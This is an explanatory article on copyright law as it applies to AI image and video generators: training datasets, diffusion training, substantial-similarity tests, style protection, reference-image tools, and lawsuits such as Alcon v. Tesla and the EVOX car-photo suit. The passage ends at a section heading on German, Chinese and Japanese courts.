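# Copyright and attribution when AI systems use existing artworks, comics and film stills

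## How existing pictures get into an image or video generator

An image or video generator is an AI system that makes pictures or clips from a written description, other pictures, or both. Examples include Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, Google's Veo and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models. All of them depend on pictures that people made earlier, many of which belong to others, such as illustrators, photo agencies, comics publishers and film studios. Lawsuits and new statutes deal with whether developers and users may copy these pictures without asking and whether they owe the makers payment or credit, and people have long argued about what is fair.

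Existing pictures reach a generator by four routes. A developer can train a model on a large collection, often billions of pictures, by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, on one example after another. Somebody else can then fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a small set, such as one artist's drawings or pictures of one character. A user can supply a reference image, an existing picture for the output to follow. Or the user can type a prompt that names an artist, a character or a film, without supplying a picture. Who does the copying, and how often, differs by route, which matters because copyright is primarily a right over copies.

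### The basic rules of copyright

In the United States, copyright belongs to the author as soon as a work is created in fixed form, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire under the 1976 Copyright Act*. A pencilled page counts as fixed form. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the Office's study of AI training, lists the owner's exclusive rights as the rights to reproduce the work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare works based on it (derivative works), such as a film of a comic.

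Anyone else who does one of these things infringes copyright unless they have a licence (the owner's permission) or are covered by an exception (a legal rule that allows the use without permission). To prove infringement, the owner must show that the copyright is valid and that the other person copied original parts of the work.

Fair use is the main American exception. It is a defence, so the person who copied has to prove it. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* gives criticism, news reporting, teaching and research among its examples of suitable purposes, and courts weigh four factors case by case:

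1. what the use is for, and whether it is commercial;
2. what kind of work the user copied;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part is;
4. what the use does to the market for the work, or to its value.

A company often owns the copyright in a comic or film because of a rule called work made for hire, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* explains. When an employee makes a work as part of the job, the law treats the employer as the author. The same happens with some commissioned works, if everyone involved signs a written agreement that says so and the work falls into one of nine categories. These categories include parts of a motion picture and contributions to a collective work, such as a periodical or an anthology. A freelancer's stand-alone graphic novel doesn't fit easily into any of the nine, so a publisher that wants the copyright has to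 acquire it by contract. An author who signed rights away can sometimes end the transfer decades later, but this isn't possible for a work made for hire.

The creator, who drew the panel or designed the shot, and the rights holder, who owns the copyright, may want different things. A publisher can license its whole archive for training even if the people who drew it object. An artist who wants to sue over a character drawn for hire may not own the copyright needed to do so.

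### How developers build a training collection

The best-documented large collection, now historical, contains 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and texts. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisation LAION assembled it. LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose recent snapshots each covered around three billion pages. It searched the code of those pages for images with alt-text, the short description that screen readers read aloud to people who cannot see the picture. It downloaded the images and discarded very small files and very short texts. It then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches a picture, and dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.

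The filters checked pictures for size, safety and how well they matched their text. None checked who owned a picture, although each entry included a score for how likely the picture was to have a watermark.

LAION released the addresses and captions of pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Its makers still copied the pictures, though some people say they didn't. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that they had to download the images to score them, and discarded them afterwards. Everyone who trains on the list has to download the images again, so releasing a list of links leads to more copying, by more people. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the collection only for academic research. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on three subsets of the collection, one made up of images that an automatic scorer had rated as attractive.

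The captions matter as much as the pictures. If the alt-text beside a drawing names the artist or character, training links that name to a look, which is why naming the artist or character in a prompt can work. Developers also use captions written by another model.

A film is a series of still images, and a developer can extract single frames as pictures or train on short runs of them. A two-minute trailer at 24 frames a second contains 2,880 stills. The U.S. Copyright Office, citing press reports, says some developers have used stream-ripping software to download millions of video or subtitle files from YouTube; the maker of one video model apparently searched for clips of people "hitting a pinata" and "jaywalking". Google owns YouTube, so it doesn't need such software to train its Veo 3 video model on YouTube videos, which it does. TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's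 AI 'Responsibly'* reports that creators cannot opt out.

LAION published a web interface that let anyone search its collection. Developers of current commercial generators offer much less, even though two laws now require them to describe their data. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content, which according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* should help copyright holders, among others, to exercise their rights. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code has required documentation of training data since 1 January 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found only five of the European summaries by 12 January 2026, after an exhaustive search. Enforcement in Europe began on 2 August, and that week the AI Accountability Lab counted 39, as reported in *Enforcement day is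 here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

The summaries contain little beyond orders of magnitude. Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. In the form's field for the most relevant domain names crawled, Midjourney entered ".com, .org, and .net". It also reported less than a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of annotations and captions. That averages less than one token per image, so either most of the images had no caption or the company left most captions out of the count.

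Black Forest Labs' *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for its model FLUX 3, has the same size brackets for images and video. The company says that it did not use crawlers and that it acquired data from third parties under confidential agreements, so the original source of the pictures is not disclosed. The only dataset it names is Egocentric-100K. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the model family that includes Gemini 3 Pro Image, describes the image data as "photography, diagrams, and illustrations".

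The Californian documents are shorter but more open about copyright. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* acknowledges data "that may be protected by copyright". Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) adds that the company uses such data "under fair use", a legal position that a court could reject.

A comics artist who reads the disclosures from Midjourney, Google, OpenAI or Black Forest Labs cannot find out whether a particular page is in the training data. Some other developers are more exact about their sources. Databricks' *California AB 2013 Disclosure* identifies ImageAI's training data as about 550 million Shutterstock images from contributors who took part in a licensing programme. Researchers at Cornell trained the CommonCanvas model on roughly 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licences, and they describe its results as comparable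 to those of Stable Diffusion 2.

### What training does with a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. Such a model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. To a computer a picture is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, which Ho and colleagues scaled to run from −1 to 1. Noise is a list of the same length filled with random numbers from a bell curve. Training mixes the two:

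xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The noisy picture (xₜ) is the original (x₀) multiplied by one factor, plus noise (ε) multiplied by another. As the step number t rises from 1 to 1,000, ᾱₜ falls from close to 1, which leaves the picture almost clean, to close to 0, which leaves almost pure noise. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the factors at step 100 are about 0.95 for the picture and 0.32 for the noise. At step 500 they are 0.28 and 0.96, and at step 1,000 the picture's factor is below 0.01.

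One round of training then goes as follows:

1. The program takes a picture from the collection, picks a step number at random and draws fresh noise.
2. It mixes picture and noise by the formula.
3. The model receives the noisy picture and the step number, and predicts the noise. In a text-to-image model it receives the caption as well.
4. The program measures the error, ‖ε − f(xₜ, t)‖², where f is the model's prediction: it takes the difference between true and predicted noise at every point, squares it and adds up the results.
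5. It changes the weights slightly, in the direction that makes this error smaller.

The program repeats this with other pictures, other noise and other step numbers until the error stops falling. To make a picture, the program starts from random noise, has the model predict the noise in it, and removes a little. It repeats these steps 1,000 times in the original version. If a caption guides the process, the resulting picture fits the words.

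This objective does not require the model to store pictures, but a model that could recall a picture exactly would predict the noise added to it very well. How often models memorise pictures in this way has to be measured.

Black Forest Labs (2024) built FLUX.1, a newer image generator, on flow matching, a more general method that includes diffusion as a special case. For *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, Greenberg (2025) had to work out the model's design from its source code because the company had published no official documentation of the architecture or the training. Other image models predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. All of these methods require the developer to load the actual training pictures into a computer.

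### One comic panel along the four routes

Suppose that a staff artist draws a panel in which a masked heroine lands on a wet rooftop. The publisher owns the copyright and posts the panel on its website, with alt-text that names the heroine and the artist. It has licensed the panel to no one. Copies can then arise at these points:

| Route | Who copies | Points at which a copy of the panel arises |
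|---|---|---|
| Training | The maker of the collection, then the developer | Download for scoring; second download for training; resized, converted and filtered versions; transfer to fast storage; batches in memory; possibly the weights; possibly an output |
| Fine-tuning | Often a hobbyist or a small studio | Download or scan; cropped version; batches in memory; possibly the add-on file and every later download of it; possibly an output |
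| Reference image | The user, then the service | The user's own file; upload to the service; working version for the model; possibly a saved history; possibly an output |
| Text prompt | Nobody, when the user types it | Possibly an output |

Of the copies made in training, the early ones are the least disputed. The U.S. Copyright Office considers that downloading and preparing works clearly involves the right of reproduction, and that deleting the files later does not change that. It is less certain whether the batches held in memory count as copies, because US law requires a copy to last for more than a "transitory duration". One court held that a program loaded into a computer's working memory met that test, but another found that 1.2 seconds in a buffer did not. The answer may matter little, because the developer has already made so many longer-lived copies. The main dispute is over the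 model's weights. In the Office's view, copying them infringes only where they have retained substantial protected expression from the work.

Fine-tuning repeats this process on a small scale. A fan who wants new pictures of the heroine might gather twenty panels and train a LoRA, a small add-on file that makes an existing model draw her. The rooftop panel is now one of twenty training pictures instead of one of billions. The copying is also done by a private person rather than a company with lawyers, and that person may post the file for anyone to download.

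A user can also supply a picture as a reference image, for example by uploading a comic panel and asking for the same heroine in a new scene. The service copies the panel and uses it to guide the output, without changing the model's weights. Midjourney reports that it has trained on text and images from users' interactions with its model. Black Forest Labs reports that it may have trained on data from customers who use its models through a programming interface, unless they opted out. An uploaded panel may therefore end up in the next training collection, whether or not the user had any right to it.

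If a user types only the name of a masked heroine and the generator shows her with her mask, the likeness must come from the model, because the user supplied no picture. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", for which a model produced an image nearly identical to a portrait in its training data. If the product first searches the web and passes the results to the model, the likeness may come from those results instead, and retrieving them makes new copies.

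Each of the four routes can produce a copy of the panel or a derivative work. Users have already obtained recognisable characters and near-exact replicas of film stills. Whether a looser resemblance infringes copyright depends on which parts of a drawing the law protects.

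## What copyright protects in an artwork, a comic or a film still

Copyright protects expression, the particular form an author gives an idea, but not the idea itself. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act also excludes concepts, procedures and methods, however original. In the rooftop panel, a masked woman who fights crime at night is an idea, and any artist may draw one. The publisher's copyright covers how its artist drew her: the costume, the crouch as she lands, the angle from which the reader sees the roof, and the arrangement of light and dark.

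Copyright also doesn't protect a genre, such as superhero comics or film noir. Nor does it protect stock scenes, which are the settings and incidents that a subject more or less dictates, such as a superhero standing on a rooftop in the rain. Style is an artist's or studio's recurring manner, such as its use of line, its palette or how it proportions faces. Courts usually treat style as unprotected too, but it is much harder to separate from protected expression.

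The difference between idea and expression is mostly one of detail. "A woman lands on a roof" is an idea. The description becomes expression at some point as it gains details such as a torn cape, a low viewpoint and a neon sign reflected in a puddle. Judge Learned Hand, comparing a stage play with a film in *Nichols v. Universal* (1930), thought nobody would ever be able to say where that point is.

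### How courts compare two works

An artist who independently draws a similar panel does not infringe copyright. If the artist did copy, the owner must still show that the artist took enough protected expression. American courts call this substantial similarity, and they test for it in different ways. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Its test matters most here because artists and companies have brought many of the suits over image generators in California.

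The Ninth Circuit's test has two parts, and the copyright owner must succeed on both. In the objective part, known as the extrinsic test, the court separates a work into its elements, sets aside those that copyright doesn't protect and compares the rest. A judge can decide this part with the help of expert witnesses, according to the IP Policy Institute's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026). In the subjective part, or intrinsic test, the jury decides whether an ordinary observer would find the two works similar in their "total concept and feel". Experts may not give an opinion on that, according to Lathrop GPM's *Judges Call to Fundamentally Overhaul the Ninth Circuit's Test for Copyright Infringement*.

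The phrase comes from a 1970 dispute over greeting cards, recounted in Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test*. Most elements of the cards, such as common phrases, could not be protected on their own, but the appeals court found the cards as a whole too similar. Considering the overall impression helped the copyright owner in that case, but it has recently hurt another owner.

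Jeffrey Sedlik photographed Miles Davis in 1989, and the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg (Kat Von D) later tattooed a photorealistic version of the portrait on a friend. A jury found that the tattoo did not infringe. In *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel let the verdict stand because it rested on the intrinsic test, but two of the judges criticized the test itself. Judge Johnstone called it standardless. In June the court vacated that opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. In the autumn Sedlik's lawyer urged the larger panel to abolish the intrinsic test, as Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports.

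The present rules favour defendants. A judge who finds too little objective similarity can end the case before trial. A copyright owner who gets past the judge still has to persuade a jury, and an appeal will rarely help if the jury's impression is against the owner.

### Artworks and photographs

In a painting or drawing, nearly everything is the artist's choice, so protection is broad. Photographers choose the angle, light, lens and moment, and sometimes stage the scene, but they don't invent their subjects. In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), the Ninth Circuit considered a photograph of Michael Jordan leaping towards a basket with his legs spread like a ballet dancer's. Nike had commissioned its own photograph of a similar leap. The court ruled for Nike because nobody can own the idea of that pose, and the two photographers had placed the limbs, the background and the hoop differently. The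 first photographer's copyright covered his selection and arrangement of such elements.

Copyright protection is narrower still when there are few sensible ways to take a picture. In *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits* (2003), a case about advertising photographs of a blue vodka bottle, the Ninth Circuit held that a plain product shot has "thin" copyright, which a later picture infringes only if it is virtually identical. Skyy won because its later photographs had different lighting, angles and shadows.

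### Panels and characters in a comic

A comic panel is a drawing and gets a drawing's protection, whatever technique the copier uses to redraw it. Many comics characters also have protection of their own, which reaches pictures that match no existing panel. In the Ninth Circuit's *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about a man who sold replicas of the Batmobile, the court set out three conditions:

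1. The character generally has physical as well as conceptual qualities, so that it is more than a name and a description.
2. It is delineated well enough for people to recognise it whenever it appears. Its traits must be consistent, though its appearance may change.
3. It is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression. A stock character does not qualify.

Batman's car, the Batmobile, passed the test for copyright protection as a character. It had appeared in drawings and as a real vehicle on screen. Since 1941 it had nearly always had a bat-like look, and it was always a powerful crime-fighting car with the latest gadgets. It also had a famous name. Mark Towle, who sold replicas of the car, pointed out that the Batmobile was a tank in a 1988 comic. The judges compared this to a change of costume, like James Bond changing from swimming trunks into a tuxedo.

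The rooftop heroine would not qualify for copyright protection as a character if she had only a mask and cape. The court's example of a stock character was a masked magician in standard magician's clothes. If every issue instead gave the heroine a cracked porcelain half-mask, a mechanical hand that fires climbing lines and a terror of enclosed spaces, she would probably qualify. A generated picture of her on a beach could then infringe, even though the publisher never put her there.

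Towle had copied the cars from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, which other companies had made under licence. DC could still sue because those cars drew on its underlying character. By the same reasoning, a generated picture of a comics hero in a film costume may infringe the comics publisher's copyright as well as the studio's.

### A single frame of a film

US copyright law treats a film as a series of related images, and the owner's right of public display expressly covers the individual images. A two-hour film has about 172,800 frames, so one frame is a tiny share of the whole. But courts also consider how important the copied part is, and a single still can show a complete character design, a set and a lighting scheme.

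A drawing of a film frame can also count as a copy. In *Time Inc. v. Bernard Geis Associates* (1968), a publisher had hired an artist to make charcoal sketches of frames from Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination. The court regarded the sketches as copies but held that they were fair use.

A film still also contains things that the studio's copyright doesn't cover. A detective under a street lamp is a stock scene, which anyone may use. Copyright doesn't protect the actor's face either, though state laws on the commercial use of a person's likeness may apply. Someone who asks an image generator for a rainy street "like a 1940s thriller" has taken little that copyright covers, unless the output repeats the framing, set and figures of a particular shot.

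### Three hard cases

In late March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and within days social media were full of family photographs and memes redrawn to look like films by the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI said it blocked requests for the style of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles. This distinction was company policy, not law, and it was odd in this case because many people associate the Ghibli look with one living director, Hayao Miyazaki.

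In a typical portrait of this kind, the people, poses and setting come from the user's photograph, while the soft colours, simple rounded faces and painted-looking backgrounds come from Ghibli. If no frame of any Ghibli film shares the portrait's composition, a court could not find the portrait substantially similar to any particular work, and the claim over the output is weak. The claim becomes much stronger if the generator adds the forest spirit Totoro, because he is a distinctive character. Whether the portrait is lawful does not settle whether a developer could lawfully copy the films for training.

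The illustrators who sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in *Andersen v. Stability AI* met the same obstacle. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* reports that they complained of, among other things, works generated "in the style" of the artists. Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* reports that in 2023 Judge Orrick doubted that claims over outputs could succeed without substantial similarity to the artists' own works. The artists later added a claim based on trade dress, a part of trademark law that protects a look by which buyers recognise the source of goods. Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* lists it among the claims against Midjourney. For a trade dress claim, the artist doesn't need to point to one copied picture, but has to prove that the public treats the look as a sign of origin.

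A copyright owner has an easier case when everyone recognises a character, even if nobody has named it. In 1995 a federal court in Los Angeles halted a Honda commercial in which a suave man and his companion, chased by a helicopter, shake a villain with metal arms off the roof of their car. The commercial never mentioned James Bond, but the court found that it probably infringed because the traits were Bond's. Image generators often raise the same issue. Gary Marcus and Reid Southen reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2024 that the prompt "animated toys" produced characters from *Toy Story*. Leaving a character's name out of the prompt doesn't change what the picture shows. Disney has sued Midjourney over Disney characters.

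The dispute over car photographs is the closest of the three. EVOX Productions photographs almost every car model sold in the United States and licenses the pictures to dealers and car websites. In its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026), the company says that LAION's English-language collection links to at least 103,957 EVOX photographs. It accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of copying these photographs for training and of generating pictures too similar to them. As evidence, it shows its photographs of six cars, including a 2021 Ford Explorer, beside generated pictures of the same models.

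The shared features are soft-edged shadows, colourless grey reflections, a similar distance, a camera level with the top of the wheel wells, and the same rotation of the car in three-quarter views. EVOX claims the combination and disclaims a monopoly on any single feature. In October the three defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability argues that EVOX is trying to own a photographic "look" instead of expression. The hearing is due on 11 January 2027. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *EVOX Productions, maker of car images, enlists 3rd law firm* (2026) reports that EVOX has also sued Stanford University, Google and Midjourney.

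EVOX argues that there are almost infinitely many angles, heights and lighting set-ups for a car, yet the generators keep reproducing the ones it uses. If true, this is good evidence that the models learned from its pictures, but not that copyright protects what they learned. EVOX describes its studio and editing techniques as solutions to a practical problem, unwanted reflections on polished paint, which makes them look like a method. The vodka-bottle ruling also suggests that protection for product shots is thin. According to IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026), *Yonay v. Paramount*, a January decision on the film *Top Gun: Maverick*, confirms that the Ninth Circuit strictly filters out unprotected elements and limits claims to a selection and arrangement of them. The claim over outputs therefore looks weak unless some of the generated cars are nearly identical to particular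 photographs. The claim over training copies doesn't depend on these points.

### What a style score can tell a court

Computer scientists have tried to measure style. Somepalli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, collected 511,921 pictures with 3,840 style tags, such as the names of artists and movements. They trained a model to turn each picture into a list of numbers so that pictures with the same tags get similar lists. The score for two pictures with lists u and v is

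s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It reaches 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. The researchers tested the method on about 80,000 artworks by 1,119 artists from the online collection WikiArt. In nearly two-thirds of cases, the closest match to a picture was by the same artist.

Moayeri and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, argued that style belongs to a body of work, so they compared sets of pictures. Their tool, ArtSavant, uses a reference collection of works by 372 prolific artists and two methods. One is a trained classifier, and the other describes pictures with readable tags and looks for combinations that recur in one artist's work but rarely appear in anyone else's, so that a judge could see the reasons for a match. With simple prompts, three generators of the time appeared to copy the styles of only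 about 20% of the artists, though results may differ for newer generators.

*IntroStyle* (Kumar, Mu and Vasconcelos, 2024) takes its measurements of style from inside an existing diffusion model, so it needs no special training. It also includes a set of synthetic pictures built to separate style from subject, because a method that seems to recognise Monet's style may only be recognising water lilies.

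A high score could help an artist prove copying, especially if the outputs match that artist far better than others in the same tradition. ArtSavant's tags might also help an expert in the objective part of the Ninth Circuit's test. But no score separates protected from unprotected elements, and an expert could not use one to tell the jury about total concept and feel. A more basic problem is that a good style measure ignores the subject, while much of the protected expression in a comic is the character and what happens in the panel. Somebody who repaints the rooftop panel in watercolour, figure for figure, could infringe despite a low style score, and a new scene in the artist's exact manner would score high but probably be lawful.

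### Should copyright protect style?

The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, defines style as a combination of expressive choices. Anyone may be free to use each choice on its own, but the combination may be protected expression. He adds that courts regularly find such expression across several works, so an artist might not have to identify one particular picture that was copied. The law on characters partly supports this, because a character's traits build up over many issues or films.

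In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a court found that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed the copyright in Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the world as seen from Manhattan. The court treated style as one ingredient of expression, but the poster had also copied particular buildings and much of the layout, so the case doesn't establish that copying style alone is infringement.

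Supporters of protecting style can also argue that a human imitator needs years to learn a style and then makes one picture at a time, while a generator can supply thousands of people in an afternoon. This difference in scale is a good reason to worry about artists' incomes, but it does little to establish where one style ends and another begins. Much of the Ghibli look, for instance, belongs to a wider tradition of Japanese animation. The U.S. Copyright Office took artists' concerns about imitation seriously in its 2024 study of digital replicas, but declined to recommend a right in style.

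A right in style could also end up with the wrong people. If a publisher owns an artist's drawings as works made for hire, it might also own their style, and the artist could then risk infringement by drawing the same way for a competitor. A similar dispute arose in *Franklin Mint v. National Wildlife Art Exchange* (1978). The painter Albert Gilbert had sold a watercolour of cardinals together with its copyright, and later painted cardinals again for another company. The first buyer claimed infringement and lost, but it might have won if there had been a broad right in style.

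## Giving a generator one existing picture to work from

When a user uploads the rooftop panel as a reference image, the generator clearly had access to the picture. An artist suing over training often struggles to prove such access. How much of the panel reaches the output is uncertain and depends on how the tool uses it.

### Image-to-image generation and its strength setting

A diffusion model normally starts from pure noise. In image-to-image generation, which Chenlin Meng and colleagues described in *SDEdit* (2022), the program instead adds a chosen amount of noise to the user's picture. The model then removes the noise while following the prompt. Many tools let the user choose the amount with a setting called strength, from 0 to 1.

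Suppose that a generator makes pictures in 50 steps. At strength 0.3, common open-source software skips the first 35 steps and runs the last 15, because 0.3 × 50 = 15. At strength 0.8 it skips 10 and runs 40. With the noise schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the starting mixtures are roughly these:

| Strength | Steps run | Panel multiplied by | Noise multiplied by | What tends to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
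| 0.3 | 15 of 50 | 0.63 | 0.78 | Pose, outlines, costume, much of the shading |
| 0.8 | 40 of 50 | 0.04 | more than 0.99 | Rough layout, large areas of light and dark |

Even at a factor of 0.04, large shapes in the picture remain detectable because noise averages out over large areas. In a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the average of the 10,000 random values is typically only about 0.01 from zero (1/√10,000). A black roof and a white sky, at −1 and 1 on the model's scale, would still differ by 0.08 on average, so the model can detect the skyline. A one-pixel-wide crack in the heroine's mask is lost in the noise. The model generates a new mask or none, depending on the prompt.

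The same strength setting can have different effects in different products. Some noise schedules leave more of the original picture at 0.8 than others do, and many generators add the noise to a compressed version of the picture instead of to its pixels. A court therefore couldn't treat any particular strength as the point where infringement begins, and would have to look at the resulting picture.

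### Embeddings, structure guides and several references at once

Other methods pass on different parts of a picture. An image embedding is a list of numbers that summarises what a picture shows and roughly how it looks. Hu Ye and colleagues (2023) built IP-Adapter, an add-on that feeds such a list into an existing generator. The generator already has layers that draw on the text prompt through a calculation called attention. IP-Adapter adds a parallel set for the image and sums the two:

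result = attention(text) + λ · attention(image)

With λ at 0 the reference picture has no effect, and a higher λ gives it more weight. The embedding keeps little information about where each line goes, so a user can generate the masked heroine in a new pose on a beach. This matters if copyright protects her as a character.

Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala (2023) designed ControlNet to steer a generator with a structure guide, which is a map taken from a picture, such as its edges, its depth or the position of a person's limbs. The colours and surfaces come from the prompt and the model. A limb map taken from a photograph carries little more than a pose, which anyone may use. But an edge map of a comic panel is close to the inked drawing, so the user may give the generator most of what the artist created, leaving out only the colour.

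Many newer tools give the model a much fuller version of the reference. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Kontext (2025) converts the reference into a sequence of small pieces and places them beside those of the picture in progress, so the model can use both at every step. This suits instructions such as "same woman, same mask, now indoors". Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image (November 2025) accepts up to 14 pictures at once, so a user might supply the heroine from one comic, a street from a film and a palette from a painting. With so many sources, the output may take too little from any one of them to infringe its copyright.

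Video tools also accept references. Google's Veo 3.1 accepts up to three pictures of people, objects or settings, or a picture to use as the first frame. If that first frame is a film still, the clip opens with a near-copy of it. Runway's Aleph edits an existing clip, for instance by changing the weather or the camera angle.

### Two separate copies

Uploading a comic panel to a generator and publishing the output are separate acts, and either can infringe copyright without the other. The upload puts a complete copy of the panel on the service's computers, even if the generator changes the image so much that the output is unrecognisable. The output infringes only if it is substantially similar to the panel.

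An intermediate copy is a copy made in the process of creating a different final product. The leading Ninth Circuit case is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade copied Sega's game code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, but the games it sold did not contain the copied code. The court held that the intermediate copies could still infringe because the Copyright Act makes no exception for early stages of work. But Accolade won on fair use because it had no other way to reach the unprotected functional parts of the code.

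In film and publishing cases, by contrast, judges usually compare the finished film or book with the plaintiff's work and ignore drafts. One practical reason is that designers pin film stills to mood boards and editors cut trailers to borrowed music, and a rule that made each of these copies actionable would let an owner sue over work that resembles nothing it owns. But a company that feeds a generator a still it has refused to pay for gets commercial value from it, even if the final image no longer resembles it. Under *Sega*, courts use fair use to separate the harmless cases from the others, which leads to more litigation.

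### *Alcon v. Tesla*

The main American dispute over an alleged upload concerns a still from *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), which Alcon Entertainment produced. In the film, an android detective called K explores a ruined Las Vegas in orange haze. Judge George Wu's *Tentative Rulings* (2025) sets out Alcon's account of what happened on 10 October 2024, when Tesla presented its Cybercab at the Warner Bros. studio lot in Burbank. Tesla wanted to use a still of K, seen from behind beside his flying car. Alcon says it heard of this only six hours before the event was due to begin. It refused, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it did not want to be associated with Elon Musk's politics and behaviour.

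Tesla's livestream nevertheless opened with an 11-second slide of a man in a long coat, also seen from behind, looking at a ruined city under an orange sky, with the words "Not This" in a corner. Musk told the audience that he loved "Blade Runner" and liked the coat, but didn't know "if we want that future". Alcon asserted that Musk had clearly identified the slide as a scene from the film, but Judge Wu watched the recording and concluded that he had at most suggested it.

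Alcon's lawsuit alleged two kinds of copying. The first was literal copying, in which Tesla and Musk loaded the still, or even the whole film, into an image generator and asked for a picture of K surveying Las Vegas. The second was the more usual claim that the slide itself is too similar to the film. Alcon had no direct evidence of an upload and relied on circumstantial evidence. It said Tesla had about five hours to replace the still, already held a high-resolution copy of it, and had a chief executive whose company xAI runs the image generator Grok.

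In April 2025 Wu let Alcon's claim of direct infringement against Tesla and Musk continue, mainly because their motion had hardly addressed literal copying. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk to Face Trimmed 'Blade Runner 2049' AI Ad Suit* (2025) reports that he also told the parties to try to settle. In September he dismissed several claims, and in October Alcon filed its third amended complaint, which now accused Tesla and Musk of direct infringement and Warner Bros. Discovery of contributing to it.

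Tesla and Musk then challenged the allegation of literal copying directly. They argued that only the slide could infringe, that how somebody had made it was irrelevant, and that any upload was "intermediate copying", for which the law provides no claim. They could cite Wu's own statement in *DuMond v. Reilly*, a 2021 case about books, that the method of copying "matters not at all".

Wu rejected the argument in his February 2026 *Tentative Ruling on Motion to Dismiss Third Amended Complaint*. He explained that the plaintiff in *DuMond* had complained only about a published book, whereas Alcon also complained about the act of copying the still. That claim rests on the exclusive right of reproduction and did not appear to need a finding of substantial similarity. He added that other AI cases over intermediate copies were going ahead, citing *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about books used for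 training. He also said that decisions from before this technology, even from 2017, might be of limited use.

Wu also refused to decide fair use so early, because he wanted more facts about the purpose of the use, the amount copied and the effect on the market. He pointed to *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on licensing an artwork based on a photograph, on the question of purpose. As for the market, Alcon alleges that car makers pay for exclusive links to films, and that it was negotiating with one over a *Blade Runner* television series at the time. Wu adopted the ruling as final after a hearing, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

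This ruling decided what Alcon may try to prove. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and Wu could not consider Tesla's argument that common generators, including Grok, did not accept video uploads. He also did not decide whether the slide resembles the film closely enough to infringe.

Tesla (2026) gives a different account in its answer of 5 March. It says that employees made the slide in Adobe Photoshop from a stock photograph it had licensed, and denies having put anything from the film into an AI generator. It admits that it never contacted Alcon directly. Its defences include fair use, the First Amendment and the argument that a lone figure in a ruined city is a stock scene. Tesla says that if the slide does infringe, the only loss was the fee for a clip licence, and that this loss fell on two other studios. Musk (2026), in *Musk's Answer and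 Defenses to Alcon's TAC*, denies making the slide.

If the evidence supports Tesla's account, Alcon's claim of literal copying fails and it must rely on similarity, where its case looks much weaker. The elements it claims are protected include a mood of anxiety and a theme about people's decisions over AI. A figure seen from behind before a vast landscape was also already a familiar composition in Romantic painting. Alcon's best argument is the combination of coat, cropped hair, silhouette, ruins and orange light. If the evidence instead shows an upload, Alcon would not need to win on similarity, but Tesla could still argue fair use. That defence would be weak because the car advertisement followed a refused licence.

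In the latest reported step, Alcon asked the court to order Musk to testify at a deposition. ChatGPT Is Eating the World describes the request but doesn't report a decision. The February ruling has already influenced another case. Loeb & Loeb's *Ryder v. Cameron* (2026) recounts a suit by the writer Eric Ryder over two *Avatar* sequels. Ryder argued that notes from James Cameron's writers' room were unlawful copies of a story. The court distinguished *Alcon* because Ryder's complaint had named the released films, not the notes, as the infringements, but it allowed him to try again with a theory of intermediate copying. A plaintiff in that court therefore has to allege expressly that the early copy infringes. The theory may also apply well beyond AI, to any production that keeps borrowed material in its files.

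### How courts in Germany, China and Japan approach altered pictures

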